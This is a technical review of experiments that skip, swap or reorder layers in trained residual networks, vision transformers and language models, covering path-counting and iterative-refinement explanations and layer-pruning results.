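# Skipping and reordering layers in vision transformers, compared with residual networks and language models

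## Residual blocks, vision transformers and what a skip or a swap tests

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and passes them, as a sequence of vectors, through a stack of layers. The layers share one design but have different learned weights, and they normally run in a fixed order. Researchers have tested how much each layer and its position matter by altering trained networks. They skip a layer, replace it with another or run the layers in a different order, without changing any weights, and measure how much worse the network performs. They do this partly for clues about how the layers divide the work, and partly to find layers the network can do without, which waste time and energy.

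The best-known early experiments date from 2016 and used convolutional networks, an older kind of image classifier. Researchers who later tested language models usually report that the middle layers tolerate interference while the first and last do not. Whether vision transformers behave the same way is less settled. The answer depends partly on whether layers are bypassed or moved, which are different tests.

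### The residual update

All of these networks rely on the residual connection, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced to cure a training problem. Adding layers to an ordinary convolutional network could make it worse, even on its own training images. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of validation images wrong, and the 18-layer version 27.94%. They then had each small group of layers compute a correction, which the network adds to the group's input:

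x → x + f(x)

That change reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. Here x is the vector that enters the group, and f is the function that the group's weights compute. A skip connection carries an unchanged copy of x past f and adds it to f's output. The group and its skip connection together form a block.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote out what happens when many blocks follow one another. Provided that nothing else alters the vector between blocks, the final representation is a running sum:

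x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

The running vector sum is called the residual stream. A plain network has no such sum, because each layer's output replaces its input. Ignoring the nonlinear steps, a plain network multiplies the input by one matrix after another.

This difference is why it makes sense to skip a residual block. Removing f from the block leaves x → x, so the next block receives a vector of the right size that lacks one term of the sum. If a layer is removed from a plain network, the signal has no other route, and the next layer receives a kind of vector it never received in training, perhaps of the wrong size. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) defined deletion as replacing y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1)) with y_i = y_(i−1), and described the network as a collection of many paths,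 each of which enters some blocks and bypasses others.

The definition requires the input and output to be the same size. Convolutional residual networks violate this at the few places where they shrink the image grid. Hierarchical vision transformers such as SwinV2 violate it at their patch-merging layers, which halve the resolution and double the number of channels. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, never remove the patch-merging layers. When Veit and colleagues reordered blocks, they swapped only those with compatible dimensions.

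### From patches to an answer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer (ViT) by changing the text transformer as little as they could. They split an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with P = 16 gives 196 patches. Each of these patches is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. This vector also has 768 entries in the Base model, but 1,024 in Large and 1,280 in Huge.

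Attention by itself ignores the order of the sequence, so the model adds a learned position vector to each patch token. A Base model scored about 61% on a quick ImageNet test without these position embeddings and 64% with them. They are added once, before the first block, so reordering the blocks doesn't change where they enter. Some newer models, such as DINOv3, instead rotate the attention vectors by position inside the blocks.

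The model puts one more vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence. It is learned and identical for every image, so at the input it holds no information about the picture. Some models also add register tokens, which are learned vectors that give the network working space and that no classifier uses.

The sequence then passes through 12 blocks in ViT-Base, 24 in Large or 32 in Huge. Each block has two halves, or sublayers, and each half adds its output to the stream:

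z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. It changes the copy that enters the sublayer, not the stream. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Several such "heads" run in parallel (12 in ViT-Base). Only attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately.

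For a whole block, f(x) is the sum of what the two sublayers add. Each sublayer has its own skip connection, so an experimenter can bypass the attention, the MLP or both, as Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues did in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Viespoli and Nanni write the same choice as a factor of 0 or 1 in front of each sublayer's output.

The readout follows the last block. ViT normalises the class token's final vector and, once fine-tuned for a task, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per class. Other models average the patch tokens and classify the average. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results from averaging, then traced the gap to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, both readouts work about equally well.

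The choice of readout still matters for lesion experiments. The last block's changes to the patch tokens feed directly into the output if the model averages the tokens, but they have no effect if it reads only the class token, because no later attention sublayer can carry them to that token. The late blocks deserve particular care, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that most of the change in the class token happens there.

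A decoder language model such as GPT stacks much the same blocks as a ViT, but its tokens are pieces of text and its attention is causal, meaning each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. It has no class token, and its readout gives probabilities for the next token at every position. Researchers therefore score a damaged language model on many predictions per passage, usually as perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), but a damaged classifier on one answer per image. Each position in the language model both supplies information to later positions and produces a prediction, while a ViT with a class token divides these jobs between the patches and that token.

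### Skipping, exchanging, shuffling

A skip, or lesion, bypasses a block so that its input passes on unchanged. An exchange, or swap, switches the positions of two blocks, and both still run. A shuffle runs all the blocks, or a stated range of them, in random order. A one-way replacement copies one block into another's position, so the first runs twice and the second doesn't run.

Different tests of whether a layer is "redundant" can disagree badly. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared exchange and replacement tests as ways to choose which blocks to delete from a language model. On Qwen3-8B, deleting the three blocks chosen using the exchange test raised perplexity by 10.2%, while deleting the three chosen using the replacement test raised it by 48.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were nearly equal, at 40.3% and 39.1% respectively.

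A little algebra shows where such disagreements come from. Take two neighbouring blocks, a and then b. The intact pair computes

x + a(x) + b(x + a(x)).

With a skipped, the pair computes x + b(x). Subtract, and the skip turns out to have removed

a(x) + [b(x + a(x)) − b(x)],

which is a's own update plus whatever b did differently because a had run before it.

Now exchange them. The pair computes x + b(x) + a(x + b(x)). Both updates are still present, so in the subtraction a(x) and b(x) cancel, and only the reaction of each block to the other's update remains. For small updates a derivative captures that reaction: b(x + a(x)) is roughly b(x) + J_b·a(x), where J_b, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of b's outputs with respect to its inputs. Intact minus exchanged is then approximately

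J_b·a(x) − J_a·b(x).

*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) proves this for the attention and MLP halves of a single block, and the same argument applies to any two smooth blocks. The term is second order in the size of the updates, so halving both updates shrinks it to a quarter, but shrinks the damage from a skip only to about a half. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) measures order sensitivity without the approximation, using the length of A(B(X)) − B(A(X)), the difference between the outputs when two modules are applied in each order.

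To see the sizes in a linear example, let a(x) = A·x and b(x) = B·x, with A = 0.1·[[0,1],[0,0]] and B = 0.1·[[0,0],[1,0]], and start from x = (1, 1). Block a adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first, and block b adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second.

| What runs | Output | Intact minus this | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b (intact) | (1.10, 1.11) | – | – |
| b only (a skipped) | (1.00, 1.10) | (0.10, 0.01) | 0.10 |
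| b, then a (exchanged) | (1.11, 1.10) | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 |
| b, then b (a replaced) | (1.00, 1.20) | (0.10, −0.09) | 0.13 |

The exchange moves the output about a seventh as far as the skip, but that ratio depends on the factor 0.1. With a factor of 1, both shifts have length 1.41. With a factor of 2, the exchange shifts the output by 5.7 and the skip by 4.5. An exchange therefore changes the output less than a skip only while the blocks make small changes to the stream.

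Passing one test also does not guarantee passing the other. If blocks a and b each add a tenth of their input to it, exchanging them changes nothing, but skipping one reduces the output by 0.11·x, where x is the input to the pair. A harmless exchange is therefore poor evidence that a block is idle. A harmless skip is also poor evidence that a block's position is unimportant. In the example above with x = (1, 0), block a adds nothing, so skipping it has no effect. But if the two blocks are exchanged, a receives (1, 0.1) and adds 0.01.

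The same expansion applies to longer stacks. To the same order of approximation, a reordering contributes one term of the form J_b·a − J_a·b for every pair of blocks whose order it reverses. Exchanging neighbours reverses one pair, exchanging two blocks with k others between them reverses 2k + 1, and randomly shuffling 12 blocks reverses 33 of the 66 pairs on average. Some terms may cancel, but a long-distance exchange or a full shuffle should still be expected to hurt more than a swap of neighbours, and that difference alone would be weak evidence about any particular block.

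All of this assumes small updates and mild derivatives, which real networks do not always have. Garcia estimated the norm of each block's Jacobian, roughly the largest factor by which the block's update can magnify a small change in its input, for two 24-block language models. In GPT-2-Medium it was about 18 in the first block, between 0.75 and 1.8 in the next 22, and 2.2 in the last. In Pythia-410M it was about 15 in the first block, near 1 halfway up, and 12 in the last. The approximation is rough at best at the ends of those two networks. Large norms in late blocks also matter for early lesions, because the skip connections carry any disturbance forward and each later block adds its own response to it.

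### From a changed vector to a changed answer

The direction of the shift matters as well as its length, because the normalisation before the classifier largely cancels a change that only stretches or shrinks a token's vector. Mudarisov and colleagues split each update into a part along the vector and a part at right angles to it. Only the right-angled part turns the vector, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. In their language models, keeping only the right-angled part of the MLP's output preserved most of the quality, while keeping only the other part ruined it. In the two-dimensional example, skipping *a* turns the output by about 2.5 degrees and the exchange turns it by about 0.5, so a sevenfold difference in length becomes a slightly less than fivefold difference in angle.

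The classifier then picks the highest score, so its answer changes only when a different score becomes the highest. Suppose the answer in the example is whichever coordinate is larger. The intact pair gives (1.10, 1.11), so the second coordinate wins narrowly. With a skipped, the output is (1.00, 1.10), and the second coordinate wins by more. After the exchange, the output is (1.11, 1.10), and the first coordinate wins. The exchange changes the answer even though it disturbs the output less than the skip does. Accuracy can change only when an answer changes, whereas Garcia's measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and altered models' output probabilities, captures any shift in those probabilities.

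Results also depend on whether the classifier is retrained. A frozen head is the original classifier, applied unchanged to the damaged network, while a retrained head is a new linear classifier fitted after the damage with all the blocks held fixed. A frozen head can fail because the damage removed information, or because the information survives in directions to which the old weights give little importance. Retraining can fix the second problem. Viespoli and Nanni scored pruned models on ImageNet with the original heads, leaving out DINOv3 because the version they used has no head, and then trained new heads for five epochs on 12 other datasets. Because the tasks changed along with the heads, a gap between the two sets of scores does not measure the benefit of retraining alone.

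Finally, some networks are trained with stochastic depth, often called LayerDrop in transformers, which bypasses whole blocks at random during training. The weights adjust to the missing blocks, so such a network may tolerate a skip simply because of how it was trained. Veit and colleagues trained their residual networks without stochastic depth, so any tolerance they found must have another source.

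## The 2016 experiments on residual convolutional networks

Veit and colleagues altered trained residual networks by skipping one block, skipping many at once, or exchanging pairs of blocks. They did most of this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Their main network had 110 layers, made up of 54 blocks of two convolutions each, one more convolution in front and a classifier behind. For ImageNet they used a 200-layer network with 66 blocks. They trained both without stochastic depth or any other deliberate disturbance. For comparison, they trained a VGG network, a plain stack of 15 layers without skip connections. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels (numbers per image position) so that the remaining layers would still fit together after any one was removed.

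*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) describes the 110-layer design as three stages of 18 blocks. Within a stage, the array passed from block to block stays the same size. It has 32 × 32 positions and 16 channels in the first stage, 16 × 16 positions and 32 channels in the second, and 8 × 8 positions and 64 channels in the third. The resolution therefore changes only twice. In the block where each change occurs, a projection that resizes the input replaces the skip connection, and Veit and colleagues kept this projection when they removed the rest of the block.

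### Skipping one block, then many

Removing any single layer from the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing a single block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that change resolution, where the error rose modestly. The ImageNet network gave similar results, although removing its resolution-changing blocks had a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, the sensitive blocks were about a third and two thirds of the way through the network, rather than at its ends. The ends are hard to compare with a transformer's because the test did not remove the first convolution or the classifier, which lie outside the blocks.

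When Veit and colleagues removed more and more blocks at random, the error rose smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, it was about 20%, roughly three times the intact network's 6.1%. That is an average increase of about 1.4 points per block, which would be hard to see on a chart that also has to show VGG at 90%. With 20 blocks gone, performance dropped severely. The two fragile blocks may account for some of the increase. Veit and colleagues mention excluding them only for the exchange test, and if the random draws included them, a draw of ten blocks would contain at least one of the two about a third of the time.

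Stochastic depth drops blocks at random during training. In the recipe of *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016), the chance of dropping a block rises steadily to one half at the last block. On average about 40 of 54 blocks run in training, and all 54 run afterwards. Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block test on a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more tolerant of losing a block, mostly at the blocks that change resolution. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports a clearer benefit, with residual networks becoming resilient to skipping. These findings needn't conflict. If one missing block does almost no harm to begin with, the training can improve little, and a benefit would show mainly when many blocks are missing.

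### Exchanging blocks

For the third test, Veit and colleagues picked random pairs of blocks and exchanged them, then plotted the error against how far the new order differed from the old. Their measure of order was Kendall's tau. To compute it, take every pair of blocks and check whether the two still run in their original order (a concordant pair) or the reverse (a discordant pair). With n blocks there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

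τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

An untouched network has τ = 1, a fully reversed one has τ = −1, and random orders average 0. If four blocks run in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, three of the six pairs are reversed, so τ = 0. A network of 54 blocks has 1,431 pairs. Swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and lowers τ to 0.999. Swapping the first and last blocks of an 18-block stage reverses 33 pairs and lowers τ to 0.954.

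The error rose smoothly as τ fell, and many new orders raised it only slightly. Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks of matching size and left the resolution-changing blocks in place, so no block from the third stage ever ran before a block from the first, although they describe the test as moving high-level transformations ahead of low-level ones.

Under this restriction, with the two resolution-changing blocks fixed, the order can change for only 425 of the 1,431 pairs of blocks. As a result, τ computed over all 54 blocks cannot fall below 0.41. Completely scrambling every stage leaves τ at about 0.70 on average, which could be mistaken for mild disorder. All blocks in a standard vision transformer have the same size, so researchers could later shuffle the whole stack.

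### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explained their results by unrolling the network. Write y₀ for the input to the first of three blocks and y₃ for the output of the last. Substituting each block's formula into the next gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

At each block the signal can go through f or around it. Three blocks offer 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, and n blocks offer 2ⁿ. If every f is linear, the routes separate into eight terms:

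y₃ = (1 + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₂f₁ + f₃f₁ + f₃f₂ + f₃f₂f₁) y₀,

where f₂f₁ means f₁ first and then f₂. Skipping block 2 leaves 1 + f₁ + f₃ + f₃f₁, which is four routes. Any block lies on half of the routes, so one skip always halves their number. A plain three-layer network has only the route f₃f₂f₁.

This led Veit and colleagues to compare a residual network to an ensemble, a set of separately usable models whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble gets worse gradually as models are removed. Skipping 10 of 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, which is 1 in 1,024, though Veit and colleagues give the fraction as roughly one in a million.

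They also argued that most of those paths hardly matter. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95% of the paths through 54 blocks enter between 19 and 35 of them. To see which lengths contribute to learning, they sent the training signal (the gradient) backwards through the f of k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others. Its strength fell roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied this strength by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new network with only 23 random blocks active at each step, to favour paths of about that length. It reached 5.96% error, against 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

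Skipping blocks removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. If d of n blocks are skipped, the fraction of x-block paths that survive is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. With 10 of 54 blocks skipped, 34% of the 5-block paths survive but only 1.5% of the 17-block paths. With 20 skipped, the figures are 9% and 0.005%. Veit and colleagues used this to explain why the error stays moderate up to about ten skips and is severe by twenty. Their explanation fits the shape of the error curve reasonably well, but it wrongly treats the paths as separate contributions that can be counted.

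Reviewers raised this before publication, in reports that NIPS (2016) posted with the paper. One pointed out that the expansion into 2ⁿ terms is exact only when the blocks are linear, which real blocks are not. Another noted that the unrolled formula for three blocks adds up four terms, not eight. Two complained that the paper did not adequately define "ensemble". An earlier version was titled *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Veit and colleagues thank the reviewers for suggesting the final title, which replaces "are Exponential Ensembles" with "Behave Like Ensembles".

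Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what replaces the eight terms when blocks are nonlinear. They multiplied every update by a factor λ and expanded the stack in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms of order λ³ and above.

Here z is the vector that enters the stack, Fᵢ is the update function of block i, and F′ⱼ(z) is the Jacobian of Fⱼ at z. A two-block term feeds the output of Fᵢ into a linear approximation of Fⱼ, not into Fⱼ itself. The "members" also share weights, unlike those of an ordinary ensemble. But the formula does support part of the ensemble reading, because the λ term is a sum of one-block models and is the same in any block order. Order first matters at λ², which agrees with the two-block algebra given earlier.

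Real networks may be far from the range where the first terms dominate. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet pictures with every possible subset of blocks switched on. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks, which gives 256 subsets, and ResNet-34 has 16, which gives 65,536. If the full network worked as an ensemble of these subnetworks, averaging their outputs should roughly reproduce its output. The top class from the average matched the full network's for 0.6% of images on ResNet-18 and 2.5% on ResNet-34.

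That result is less surprising given the 2016 curve, because a typical subset lacks half the blocks, and Veit and colleagues had already seen severe damage with 20 of 54 missing. It still counts against calling the network an ensemble, since the typical member of a useful ensemble should work on its own.

Yan and colleagues also measured interactions between blocks. For two blocks, the interaction is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither), where v is a class score and every other block is off. A similar formula for larger groups subtracts whatever the smaller groups inside them already explain. The total squared size of the interactions peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34, partly because there are more middle-sized groups than small or large ones. A five-block interaction in ResNet-18 also combines 32 outputs, all from networks that lack at least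 three of their eight blocks and so are far from the trained one. The peak is therefore poor evidence about what skipping one or two blocks does to an otherwise intact network, but it does make the full network hard to interpret as a sum of short, independent paths.

### Refining one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of the stage's output features and the later blocks refine it, rather than each building a new representation. This would explain why a block still works when its input has changed, a question that the ensemble reading leaves open. Skipping a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features. Blocks in the same stage should also be partly interchangeable, because they all read and write the same kind of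 representation. New features appear where the resolution changes.

Formally, they proposed that a feature's value after each block is an unbiased estimate of the value it is converging to, so a block's update should average zero over many images. This would also answer a puzzle that one of the NIPS referees raised. A block could add the same constant vector to every image's features without hurting the trained network, because later blocks could learn to compensate for it. Skipping that block would then remove the constant and disrupt the later blocks, but the skips evidently did no such harm. An average update of zero would explain this, because it means that the blocks add no such constant.

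Greff and colleagues tested the proposal on a 50-layer ImageNet network with 5,000 validation images. In the first three stages, the average estimation error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low. If the target is the stage's final output, the shrinking spread is weaker support than it seems, because fewer updates remain towards the end of a stage and the distance to that output would tend to shrink in almost any residual network.

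They ran no skips or exchanges of their own for this paper and relied on those of Veit and colleagues. The same three authors had, however, published a skipping test a year earlier. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, introduced highway networks, where a learned gate T between 0 and 1 sets how much of each number a layer replaces:

y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x)).

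H is the layer's ordinary transformation. Setting T to 0 makes the layer copy its input, so the layer is skipped. The researchers skipped each layer in turn in two 50-layer networks and measured performance on the training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, skipping any one early layer raised the error significantly, while skipping any one of layers 15 to 45 made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, skipping any one of roughly the first 40 layers noticeably reduced performance. The researchers did not try reordering layers.

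Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the refinement idea a second form. If a block's update F(h) is small, the loss L after it is approximately

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h.

Training lowers the loss L, so it should push each block's update F(h) to point against the gradient ∂L/∂h. In measurements on CIFAR-10, every block's update did so on average, and the later blocks' updates did so more strongly. Such a block makes a small correction to an estimate that earlier blocks have already begun to form.

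Jastrzębski and colleagues also skipped single blocks in four designs. Skipping any one block caused no drastic loss in the 110-layer network or in a wide network with 12 blocks. The other two designs had no projections between stages. One kept the same resolution throughout its 10 blocks, and the other had 30 blocks and used simple averaging to shrink the image. In both, skipping the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while skipping most of the later ones did little. The first block's update was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to, and later updates were much smaller. They concluded that the early blocks must build the network's features if projections don't.

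### What path counting leaves unexplained

Both readings predict that a residual network will survive the loss of a block, that a VGG network will not, and that damage will grow gradually as more blocks are skipped. They differ on which blocks matter. Every block lies on exactly half of the paths, and on as many paths of any given length as every other block. Path counting therefore does not explain the bumps in error that Veit and colleagues found at the blocks that change resolution. It also does not explain why, when Jastrzębski and colleagues removed one block out of ten, losing the first ruined a network but losing a later one usually did little. Nor does it explain why the highway networks, with 49 gated layers each, had very different profiles of damage on digits and on pictures. The refinement reading does predict the bumps, because the blocks that change resolution produce the first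 estimate in a new set of features. It is vaguer about the highway results, which Srivastava and colleagues attributed to the tasks, since digits do not need 50 layers.

Exchanges are a bigger problem for path counting. In the linear three-block example, exchanging blocks 1 and 2 turns f₂f₁ into f₁f₂ and f₃f₂f₁ into f₃f₁f₂, and leaves the other six paths alone. This changes a quarter of the paths, whereas a skip removes half. But with m other blocks between the exchanged pair, the share that changes is 3/4 − 1/2^(m+1), so an exchange disrupts more paths than a skip when two or more blocks separate the pair, as they do in most random exchanges inside an 18-block stage. If accuracy depended on the number of intact paths, these exchanges should have been very damaging. Veit and colleagues noted that reordering introduces paths that the network never used in training. Many of these paths must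 work tolerably well, and treating the network as an ensemble of trained members does not explain why. One NIPS referee judged that the exchange test did not provide sufficient grounds for the ensemble claim.

The refinement reading accounts for this better, but partly because it makes weaker predictions. Greff and colleagues expected blocks to be interchangeable "to a certain degree" and allowed that a network could learn to depend on a particular order, so few results within a stage would clearly contradict them.

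Another NIPS referee offered a simpler explanation. The referee had found in experiments that each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs. Removing or moving a small term changes the total little, whether or not the blocks are refining anything. The measurements of Jastrzębski and colleagues fit this well, since skipping a block was catastrophic where updates were large and mostly harmless where they were small. Small updates probably explain most of the tolerance in the 2016 tests, but they don't explain why the blocks after a resolution change make only small updates. The refinement reading can still help explain that.

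Jastrzębski and colleagues tested how similar the late blocks are. They ran the last block of the trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the values from growing too large. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on the 51 or so test images whose classification was closest to changing, a gain of about five images, but the loss on the whole test set got worse. They also trained networks in which all the blocks of a stage from the fifth onwards shared the same weights. Simply sharing the weights worked worse than using an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters. When they gave each repetition its own normalisation settings, the 110-layer network with shared weights reached 6.62% error, against 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for a 110-layer network with separate weights and three times the parameters. So the later blocks in a stage can share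 one set of weights with little loss of accuracy, provided that the network is trained that way.

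## Skipping and reordering layers in language transformers

All the blocks of a language transformer take in and put out vectors of the same size, so any block can run in any position. Researchers have skipped and reordered blocks in models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, and most find that changes to the middle blocks do less damage than changes to the first or last ones. The first block is more consistently essential than the last few. In tests that remove many blocks, the expendable ones are somewhat later than the middle, though which blocks look expendable depends partly on the score used.

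### Rearranging the middle

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Llama2-7B, a decoder with 32 blocks, and BERT-Large, an encoder with 24. They left Llama2's weights unchanged and scored it on five tasks: ARC (science exam questions), HellaSwag (common sense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and LAMBADA (predicting a word). To combine the tasks, they rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the intact model as 1, then took the median.

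They first tested Llama2-7B on LAMBADA while skipping one block at a time, then while swapping each block with the next. The model was fairly robust to both changes, except at the first and last few blocks. Skipping an early block was catastrophic.

Their larger tests altered a run of blocks centred on the middle of the network and left the blocks on either side unchanged. In Llama2-7B, the first 14 and last 13 blocks ran as normal when five were altered, and the first two and the last one still ran as normal when 29 were altered. The tests therefore didn't reach the fragile blocks near either end until the run was nearly as long as the network.

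Running the middle blocks in random order, averaged over ten shuffles, did less damage than running them in reverse, which did less damage than skipping them. The algebra of small updates predicts both results, because reordering keeps the updates that skipping loses, and a random shuffle reverses half as many pairs of blocks, on average, as a full reversal.

Sun and colleagues also ran the middle blocks side by side on the same input and averaged their outputs. This was worse than reversal but better than skipping. Feeding the average back through the same blocks, for three passes in all, gave the best results of any variant. They suggest that some blocks contribute only when they receive the right input, like a painter who adds wheels only after seeing the body of a car. But there is a simpler explanation. Each of the M blocks outputs x + f_i(x), so the average is

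x + (1/M)·[f_1(x) + … + f_M(x)],

which shrinks the combined update by a factor of M. Extra passes restore some of the lost size. This would also explain why the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to M.

The worst-performing variant replaced every block in the run with a copy of the centre block. Scores quickly fell to chance, so the middle blocks evidently do different things, even though each can work with input from the others.

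When Sun and colleagues skipped the same percentage of blocks in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama2, performance declined similarly in all three. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering, so even decoders of similar size differ in how well they tolerate reordered layers.

### Mathematics and written answers

Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most of these changes. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on the order of the blocks than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag do. In one example, they ran three middle blocks of Llama2-7B in parallel and gave the model a shopping problem. It set up the sums correctly but calculated 3 × $42 as $142.

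The evidence that these tasks depend on layer order is weaker than the evidence that they are fragile in general, because their scores also fell fastest when blocks were skipped and the rest kept their order. The form of the answer may matter too. GSM8K requires a written solution, which one wrong number can spoil. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its average on five multiple-choice tasks fell only from 69.3 to 64.3, but its GSM8K score fell from 48.4 to 0. Its score on NQ-Open, which asks factual questions and needs little arithmetic, fell from 27.9 to 2.0, so the damaged model evidently struggled to write answers whatever the subject. The ARC results fit the reasoning explanation better, since ARC is multiple-choice and its scores still fell steeply in the tests on Llama2.

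### One block at a time

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models with 12 to 48 blocks from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They skipped single blocks or swapped adjacent ones, then compared the altered model with the intact one on a million tokens of varied text. Their measures included the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities, and agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same next token first.

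Models with a block skipped or two neighbouring blocks exchanged kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range must exclude changes to the first block, which were catastrophic in every model and spread the model's probability over many tokens. Exchanging the last two blocks did similar harm in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle of the network, exchanging neighbours did less harm than skipping a block.

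Lad and colleagues propose that the depth profile reflects four overlapping stages:

- **Detokenization:** Early blocks join pieces of words into words and names. Attention in these blocks goes mostly to nearby tokens.
- **Feature engineering:** The next blocks build up meaning. A simple classifier trained on the stream could best tell whether two sentences used a word in the same sense when it read the middle blocks, although the stream did not yet favour any particular next token.
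- **Prediction ensembling:** From about halfway, many neurons raise the probability of particular next tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth.
- **Residual sharpening:** In the last blocks, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it, and the MLP updates grow larger.

Skipping and swapping layers provides evidence only that the early layers are fragile, the middle layers tolerate changes, and the last layers are sometimes fragile. The evidence for a boundary between the two middle stages comes from the classifiers and neuron counts. The stages are also described in terms of word pieces and next-token predictions, so a vision transformer may not have them even if its sensitivity to these changes varies with depth in a similar way.

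The evidence is much stronger for the first block than for the last. Lad and colleagues regard the first block as an extension of the embedding, because it converts raw token vectors into the form that the rest of the network uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the 2016 deletion test on language transformers and found that only the first block was crucial. Skipping any other block barely raised perplexity. Garcia gives conflicting figures for GPT-2-Medium. Garcia reports a divergence above 2 for every one-way replacement involving the last block, but below 0.10 for all neighbouring pairs except the first two blocks, including the pair that contains the last block.

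### Attention sublayers and late blocks

The group behind the Mistral experiment had earlier compared the two halves of a block. In the project called LLM-Drop, He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, gave each block or sublayer an importance score,

S = 1 − cos(X, Y),

where X is the stream before it, Y is the stream after it, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. They removed the lowest-scoring parts without retraining and averaged accuracy over eight multiple-choice tasks.

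| Removed | Llama-2-13B (40 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 8 MLP sublayers | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 whole blocks | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Removing eight attention sublayers made almost no difference. Surprisingly, Mistral did worse without eight MLP sublayers than without eight whole blocks, but the method ranks MLP sublayers and blocks separately, so the eight MLPs need not come from those eight blocks. Llama-3-8B's score fell only from 67.6 to 67.4 without eight attention sublayers, but to 55.4 without 16. Llama-3-70B's score did not fall without 32 of its 80 attention sublayers. A separate study, *Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It*, removed a third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B and measured an average loss of 0.9%.

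Expendable attention sublayers are mostly in the later layers. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) lists the order in which a method that scores attention sublayers on ordinary web text would drop them. In Mistral-7B, it would drop all 16 in the second half before any in the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 15 dropped are also in the second half, but the model's final attention sublayer is dropped seventeenth. In both models, the first few sublayers are among the last dropped.

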